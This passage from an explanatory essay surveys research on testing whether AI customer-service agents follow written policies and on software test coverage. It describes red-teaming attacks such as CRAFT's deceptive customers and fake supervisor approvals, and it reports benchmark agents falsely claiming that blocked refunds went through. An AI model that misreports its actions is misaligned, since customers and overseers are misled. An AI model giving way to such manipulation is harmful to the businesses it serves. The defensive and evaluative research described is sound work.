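Half of the broken rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 36 per cent on Qwen-3.8-Flash, appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. Quan and colleagues treat these cases as defects of the product as a whole, though it may seem unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. Their approach is surely right for Bob, who pays for the bag whoever was at fault. It is riskier when a language model has inferred the rule, because the rule may be wrong. Human reviewers judged all the rules from tool definitions to be correct, but only 80.6 per cent of those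 from general knowledge. Some of the incorrect rules had no basis, such as one against delivering to post-office boxes.

A language model also judged part of each run, but it did not determine the counts in the table. Two of the researchers reviewed every AgenTest run, and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash they confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the automatic oracle reported. For the other methods they reviewed only the reported violations, so they may not have counted violations that those methods' judges missed.

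A more serious limitation is that both models are inexpensive. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases with written policies. Gemini 3.8 scored 94 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86, while DeepSeek V4.1 scored 72 and Qwen 3.8 scored 61. Quan and colleagues tested different models, but these scores suggest that a flagship model would break fewer than 89 rules. Many companies will choose an inexpensive model anyway, because they pay for every conversation.

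### Customers who lie

AgenTest's customers are awkward, but they aren't trying to cheat. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, a system that plays a customer who is trying to cheat. CRAFT reads the company's policy, works out which facts would lead to a refusal, and plans a conversation that withholds or falsifies them. For example, a customer who wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance. The agent may accept the claim even though the airline's records would show that it is false.

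On 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid, CRAFT succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts against GPT-4o. A simulated customer who asked without any plan succeeded in 42.5 per cent. Much of the weakness therefore did not depend on clever lying.

With four attempts at each task, CRAFT succeeded at least once on 85 per cent of tasks, compared with the 99 per cent expected if the attempts had been independent. All four attempts failed on three of the 20 tasks, so some rules were harder to get around than others. The attacker could also read the full policy, which a real customer might not be able to do.

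A plain rule added to the retail domain required the agent to authenticate customers before sensitive actions. GPT-4o broke it in only 2.5 per cent of attempts, but an older Qwen model broke it in 31.7 per cent.

Later models refuse more reliably. Kang and colleagues used 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, and counted a task as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all four attempts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each succeeded on 18 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 23. By the same standard, GPT-4o had resisted the customer who simply asked in only eight of Nakash and colleagues' 20 tasks. The two sets of tasks are similar but not identical, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

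False claims did not make GPT 5.4 much worse. It still succeeded at 18 tasks when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, and at 17 when the customer falsely claimed to have passed an identity check. But these claims were fixed, whereas CRAFT adapts its story to the policy and to the agent's replies. The result shows that the simplest lies no longer have much effect, but a patient liar might still succeed.

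Customer-service agents can also fail when customers are honest. Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, had AI agents build customer-service agents from a company's internal documents, then tested those agents in 15,571 conversations. Most failures happened even though the finished agent had the rule it needed. Every model did badly when a customer corrected an earlier statement and when the company's documents left a gap in the policy. When there was a gap, the agent should have passed the customer to a person instead of guessing.

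### False reports in the Era by Eon benchmark

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including the newest, on 41 tasks, three times each, in October 2026. The tasks ran on Era, a commercial product that simulates a company's software, including its customer records, support tickets and internal chat. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40 per cent) contained a violation. The four best models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had violations in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs, and the worst model had them in 55 per cent.

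Most of the tasks contain a trap, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work. In one task, a customer writes in a support ticket that an employee already agreed to a full refund. In another, someone posts chat messages saying a closed ticket is open again. Sixteen of the 19 models treated those messages as true at least once, although the ticket system still listed the ticket as solved.

A gateway blocked every change the agents tried to make and usually notified them. The most common violation, in 290 runs, was a false claim, typically that a blocked change had gone through. A final-state check could not catch this because the records never changed. The false claims harm customers who believe a refund is coming and stop asking for it.

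Agents attempted an action that a written policy forbade in only 13 runs. That is encouraging, although few of the tasks invited such an attempt. In some tasks, the company's written instruction was itself the problem. One tells the agent never to admit that a refund was denied, and to say that the finance department is reviewing it. The researchers count following this instruction as a violation, because nobody has sent the request to the finance department.

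A model's violation rate on one kind of task was a poor guide to its rate on another. On refunds and order support, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On tasks with confidential data or planted documents, Astra had 12 in 36 runs and Opus 5.5 had three. Both models had an overall rate of 22 per cent, so a shop that compared only those rates would miss the difference on refunds and order support.

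To detect models that avoid violations by refusing everything, the researchers added "safe twins", tasks that look like traps but contain a legitimate request. Models refused these in only seven runs. A model can also have few violations while doing the job badly. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered tasks correctly.

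### Stricter instructions or enforcement in code

The easiest remedy is to write the instructions more firmly. Nakash and colleagues tried telling the agent that the policy takes priority over the customer, repeating the whole policy before every reply, and repeating only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best, but CRAFT still beat that defence more than 80 per cent of the time, averaged over five models, when it had four attempts at each task.

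Instructions about manner can also change what the agent allows. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail policies, found that in all four models tested, agents told to be very helpful denied requests significantly less often than agents told to be direct. A marketing department that rewrites the agent's tone may therefore loosen an ambiguous refund policy without meaning to.

The alternative is a check between the model and its tools, like the address check that Instagram's password resets needed. Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard, a set of code guards that inspect each tool call, with their own PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the whole conversation and the policy before approving a change. The table shows how many airline tasks each agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

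| Agent | Check | Forbidden requests (of 24) | Legitimate requests (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Instructions only | 18 | 5 |
| | Code guards | 21 | 5 |
| | Second model | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instructions only | 23 | 13 |
| | Code guards | 24 | 5 |
| | Second model | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Instructions only | 18 | 6 |
| | Code guards | 19 | 3 |
| | Second model | 24 | 6 |

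For Sonnet 4.6, the code guards prevented one more failure to refuse but cut reliable service on legitimate requests from 50 per cent to 19 per cent. The guards had access only to the tool calls, not the conversation. A booking the customer has just confirmed and one the customer has never heard of may produce identical tool calls, so the guards had to treat them the same way.

The second model avoided this drawback, but it adds a model call for every change and can also be deceived. With a false claim of a supervisor's approval, the count for GPT 5.4 with the second model was 21 of the 24 forbidden requests instead of 24. Kang and colleagues were also testing their own system against someone else's.

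Code enforces rules better when it has access to more information. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use code to check each action against a record of earlier messages and tool results, and to tell the agent why an action was blocked. The share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 34 to 62 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 64 to 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 76 to 68 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The checks added less than 7 per cent to the average running time. However, some of the airline rules depend on what the customer said, and Kang and colleagues point out that the code detects this by searching for keywords. A customer who uses different words may be refused.

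It helps to tell an agent why its action was blocked. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, most of them small, with a system that proves its decisions follow from a formal version of the policy. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the system and none with it. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the system and 68.9 per cent when the system reported only that an action had been blocked. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9 per cent, close enough to 72.7 that the difference could be due to chance.

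Very strict enforcement blocks far more legitimate work. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

Somebody also has to translate the policy into code correctly. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model do this and found that many of the resulting rules were unusable. The policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Another rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent checked a flight's status. After automatic checks had repaired or removed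 such rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and the total number of changes fell from 353 to 116.

Alice's request is a good one to check in code. The tool that adds bags could compare the reservation's owner with the logged-in customer. But it would also refuse Alice if she were Bob's wife and he had asked her to call, unless the airline gave customers a way to authorise someone else.

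Consent is harder to check because customers give it in conversation. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the customer confirms the exact change on a separate screen, and the approval works once, for that change only. This replaces interpretation with an ordinary branch in the code, but it adds a step for every honest customer.

Checks on tools don't cover what the agent tells the customer. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the reply itself still succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time with the system in place, compared with 41.0 per cent without it. Sadon and colleagues recommend scanning outgoing replies for confidential fields, which should work for something as definite as a customer's risk score. But a false promise of a refund can be worded in many ways, and detecting one requires both interpreting the sentence and checking whether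 anybody approved the refund.

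## Which tests find broken rules, and what coverage can predict

The payment app shows that a policy can be broken at full coverage, but high coverage might still make flaws less likely in general. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known test of that idea.

### An experiment with 31,000 test suites

The researchers took five large Java programs, including a compiler, a database and a charting library. Each program came with 628 to 7,947 tests written by its developers. The researchers drew tests at random from each program's set to make suites of 3, 10, 30 and so on, with 1,000 suites of each size. They measured how much code each suite covered and how many faults it found.

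The faults were artificial, created by mutation testing. In this method, a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

Coverage correlated strongly with the mutation score, but this might reflect little more than the number of tests, since a suite of 1,000 tests runs more code than a suite of 10 and also kills more mutants. For line coverage, the rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. A value of 1 means that ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

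When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. With a correlation of 0.94, the suite with the higher coverage kills more mutants in about 97 per cent of pairs. With a correlation of zero, it does so in half of them, as would be expected by chance.

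The researchers also calculated a score that counts only mutants in code that the suite ran. When they held suite size constant, coverage generally had a low correlation with this score, so it was a weak predictor of how well the tests checked the code they reached. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better, even one closely related to the measure that US regulators require for the most critical aircraft software.

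The study excluded every mutant that a program's full set of tests failed to kill, because the researchers assumed that such mutants behaved exactly like the original program. For one program, this removed 35 per cent of the mutants. Some of those were probably real faults that the developers had never thought to test for. Most of the broken policies in the earlier cases went unnoticed for the same reason.

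Holding size constant is also disputed. A developer who wants more coverage normally writes more tests, so comparing suites of equal size removes part of the benefit. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) observed that developers seldom choose between suites and instead want to know how good their existing one is. Across many open-source projects, line coverage was the best predictor of mutants killed, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that size and coverage overlap too much for that calculation to separate them. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a mutation-testing researcher also criticized the online reaction to Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper, pointing out that coverage and mutation score were strongly related before controlling for size.

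### Real bugs and malicious patches

Both 2014 studies counted mutants instead of real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used real bugs in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty version and a corrected one.

When the models wrote their tests from the corrected version, coverage was a useful guide to which models' tests would catch the bug if it came back, even when the researchers held the number of tests constant. Coverage was unreliable when the models worked from the faulty version. A model that reads faulty code may take its behaviour as correct. Given Graylog's flawed function, it could write a test in which an ordinary user creates a token for an administrator, and expect success.

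Most broken policies are of this second kind. Graylog introduced its token flaw with its new token controls, so there was no earlier correct version of the controls to learn from.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, in which one AI agent writes tests and another writes mutants, or altered versions of the code, that those tests fail to catch. AdverTest detected 11 of 12 recent Python bugs but missed the twelfth, even though its tests covered 83.8 per cent of the code. The researchers call this a reminder that high coverage does not guarantee detection, but it is weak evidence because the bug may have been in the 16.2 per cent that the tests never ran.

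Their experiment on 50 Java bugs is more informative. They varied what the test-writing agent learned about its own tests before it improved them.

| What the agent learned | Line coverage | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Which mutants had survived, and how they differed from the original | 88.17% | 27 of 50 |
| Only that some mutants had survived | 77.52% | 20 of 50 |
| Only which lines its tests had not run | 80.33% | 17 of 50 |
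| Nothing, since it had a single round | 68.62% | 13 of 50 |

The agent that pursued coverage ran slightly more code than the agent in the second row and found three fewer bugs, though that difference could be luck. The gap of ten bugs between the first and third rows is less likely to be luck. In a longer, nine-round run, coverage rose only from 88.0 to 94.8 per cent while the share of bugs detected rose from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent. Much of the improvement in detection probably came from better tests of code that the first tests had already run.

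Ordinary test suites are rather bad at catching deliberate attempts to break a product. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote 51 deceptive bug reports for private copies of five well-known Python projects. Some of the reports were complaints that a security fix had broken something and should be removed. An AI repair tool wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. The researchers ran each project's own tests on the patches. Twelve patches failed, four caused a few more failures than usual but stayed within the project's tolerance, and 35 caused no new failures.

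Thirteen of the reports were meant only to waste the developers' time, so one would not expect the resulting patches to cause new test failures. But of the 38 patches meant to create a vulnerability, 24, or almost two-thirds, still caused none.

Coverage remains good at showing which code the tests never ran, as it did for GStreamer. A high figure gives much less information.

### Five ways to test a rule

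A hotel's website might let guests cancel for free until the day before they arrive. A negative test would try to cancel on the day of arrival and pass if the site refused. But if the test's login has expired, the site refuses everything, so the test passes even if nobody programmed the deadline. The tester should therefore use the same login to cancel a similar booking the day before arrival and check that the site accepts. A greater weakness is that somebody has to think of each forbidden action. A tester who pictures customers making one payment a day will not try two payments of 60 in one day.

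Property-based testing reduces the need for such foresight. The tester states a rule that must always hold, such as "the payments in one day never add up to more than 100", and a tool generates cases and checks whether any of them break it. Two random whole-number payments between 1 and 100 add up to more than 100 about half the time, so ten pairs would almost certainly reveal the fault in the unrepaired payment app.

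Random test cases can easily miss a rare fault, and somebody must write the rule in a form a computer can check. That is easy for a rule about a daily total but much harder for "refund only damaged goods".

Mutation testing, which researchers use to study coverage, can also help developers improve their tests. In the payment app, a mutant might refuse payments of "100 or more" instead of "more than 100". The original tests, with payments of 60 and 150, give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives. The tester can then add a payment of exactly 100, which only the mutant would refuse.

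AdverTest found a real bug this way in JFreeChart, a charting library that places blocks inside a container. The library failed when the left block was wider than the container. Four other test generators tried various layouts but not that one. Two of AdverTest's 70 mutants resembled the bug and survived, which led the test-writing agent to try a container that was too narrow.

But AdverTest, like the other generators, had worked from the corrected program. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a mutant can sometimes alter a line that exists only because of the repair. Developers looking for an unknown flaw do not have the corrected version. A mutation tool changes existing lines, and the unrepaired payment app has no running total to change. Even if a tester killed every mutant of the check on single payments, a customer could still pay 60 twice.

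A tester can check rules about ownership by comparing two users' permissions. Suppose a clinic's patients can download their own letters from its website. The tester creates two patient accounts, notes which letters the first can open, and requests the same letters while logged in as the second. The website should refuse every request. This check resembles AnonVul's relational oracles. It does not depend on what the letters contain, so a tester can repeat it across hundreds of pages.

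This comparison needs a list of exceptions because, for example, a parent may be entitled to read a child's letters. It also detects only differences in what users may do. In the payment app every customer can overspend, so comparing two customers doesn't reveal the flaw.

Red-teaming is less systematic, with people attacking a product as a hostile user would and following no fixed list of tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Microsoft does this. The team found that simple tricks often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and that the weak point may lie outside the AI. In one video-processing product, an outdated copy of FFmpeg could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

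A discovered flaw is more useful if the developers turn it into a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that the flaw has not returned. If a red-teamer talks a shop's assistant into an unauthorised refund, the developers can save the conversation and replay it. They should also replay it when the supplier of the language model releases a new version because, as Zhou points out, such an update can change a product's behaviour even if the product's own code stays the same.

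The malicious patches give some evidence that finding a vulnerability once helps tests catch it if it returns. The projects' tests clearly caught seven of the 14 patches meant to undo an earlier security fix, and four of the 24 meant to introduce a new vulnerability. Developers often add a test when they repair a vulnerability, which would explain the difference.

A saved attack tests only one wording, and a model's answers to that wording can vary. Even if the model refuses 20 times out of 20, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Microsoft's team therefore recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warns that a repair can create a new risk.

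### Counting the clauses of a policy

Turning a long written policy into tests by hand takes a lot of work. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with POLARIS, a system that tests whether chatbots obey content rules, such as a ban on helping people build weapons. The rules came from 16 policies of AI companies and four Chinese regulatory documents.

POLARIS first splits each policy into single rules, so a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two. A language model translates each rule into a logical formula for the combination of people, objects and actions that would break it. The system then joins these elements into one network, adds plausible links missing from the policies, and follows random paths through it. Each path is the outline of a forbidden request, which a model writes out in ordinary language. POLARIS produced 28,660 requests for about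 $70.

Lu and colleagues count a clause as covered once POLARIS has written at least one request that would violate it. They reached 100 per cent coverage, which describes the tests rather than the chatbot's responses. With every clause covered, one of the automatic judges counted 832 violations by Llama 2, an older open model, and 13,722 by Mistral 7B.

The same measure would work badly for the payment app, whose policy has a single clause. A request to pay 150 would violate that clause, so it would count as covered even if nobody had tried two payments of 60. POLARIS could not spread the payments over two messages, because it sends only one message at a time. To this extent it repeats the problem with line coverage, since one crude attack is enough to mark a rule as covered, just as one harmless run is enough to mark a line as tested.

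The list can also omit rules, and a clause that nobody wrote, such as the one that would have protected Bob's reservation, cannot show up as untested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can be only as good as the policies they start from. Translating the policies into formulas adds errors too. A language model judged about 92 per cent of the formulas correct, and an automatic filter is meant to remove the faulty ones.

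Even so, counting clauses would have been more useful to Graylog than counting lines. Its manual already contained the rule about tokens for other users, and a list matching rules to tests would have shown that this rule had no test. One attempt to break the rule would then have been enough to find the flaw.

Other rules need more attempts. AgenTest's cooperative customer tried each rule once and missed most of the broken ones. A stricter count would require several tests per clause, such as one just over the limit, one spread over two requests and one from a different kind of user. AgenTest's Given–When–Then scenarios already partly do this. With 50 clauses and six tests for each, the company needs 300 tests, and it will be tempted to have an AI write them.

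### Should AI test what AI has built?

One argument for AI testing is scale. Microsoft's team found that it had too many products and possible attacks to test everything by hand. It built PyRIT, a free tool that writes variations of an attack, holds whole conversations with the product and scores the replies. The tool can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

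Fully automatic systems have done well too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 competition that banned human help, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests detected 69 per cent of 29 real Python bugs, while human-written tests detected 17.2 per cent. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the human tests were general-purpose and bugs in public collections tend to be ones that everyday tests missed.

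Livshits's point about rare paths counts against such testing. If a flaw needs five unusual conditions and a random test meets each of them one time in ten, only one test in 100,000 meets all five. He adds that a company's own automated attacker, unlike a real attacker, must not damage the live product.

The argument about rare paths is strong for random search but weaker for a model that reads the code. Claude Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw, which depended on such a chain of unlikely conditions, two months after Livshits wrote. Models are less reliable at finding flaws in business rules, at least for now. In AnonVul, six agents together missed more than half of the flaws.

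Ghanem's objection would apply even to a very capable tester. If similar models write a product and test it, they may have the same blind spots. Let *b* be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given feature, and *t* the chance that the tester misses such a flaw. Averaged over all features, the chance that an undetected flaw reaches customers is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

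The covariance is positive when the builder and the tester have trouble with the same features. Suppose half the features are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, *b* is 1 per cent and *t* is 10 per cent. On hard ones, *b* is 19 per cent and *t* is 90 per cent. The averages are 10 and 50 per cent, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 5 per cent of features will have an undetected flaw. The true figure is 8.6 per cent, because most of the flaws are in the hard features, where the tester usually misses them.

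Ghanem presents the claim about models that build, defend and test software as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly, though several experiments support parts of it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs from the same specification. The agents wrote 48 acceptable programs, using various models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if failures had been independent.

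*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it. If both patterns continue, using one company's model to build software and another's to test it will help less than one might hope.

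Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) provide the most direct evidence about tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs, kept those with faults that were fairly hard to expose, and asked for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written independently of it. Telling the model to reason step by step made no difference.

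Seeing the faulty code made the tests worse, so one inexpensive precaution would be for a company to have the tests written from the policy before any code exists. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that giving a model a description of the intended behaviour may help slightly, but that someone must still confirm what each test treats as correct.

Several AI-written versions of a product can also help, even if their mistakes overlap. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the combinations never failed. Much as SQLite's developers compare it with other databases, a shop could have three models program its refund rules separately and investigate every case where the results differ.

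The method fails when all three versions agree on the wrong answer. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and policies contain many such passages. For example, "at most 100 a day" may refer to a calendar day or to any period of 24 hours. If every model implements the limit per calendar day, all three versions will accept a payment of 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after it. More testing cannot settle whether this is a policy bypass, because that depends on what the company meant.
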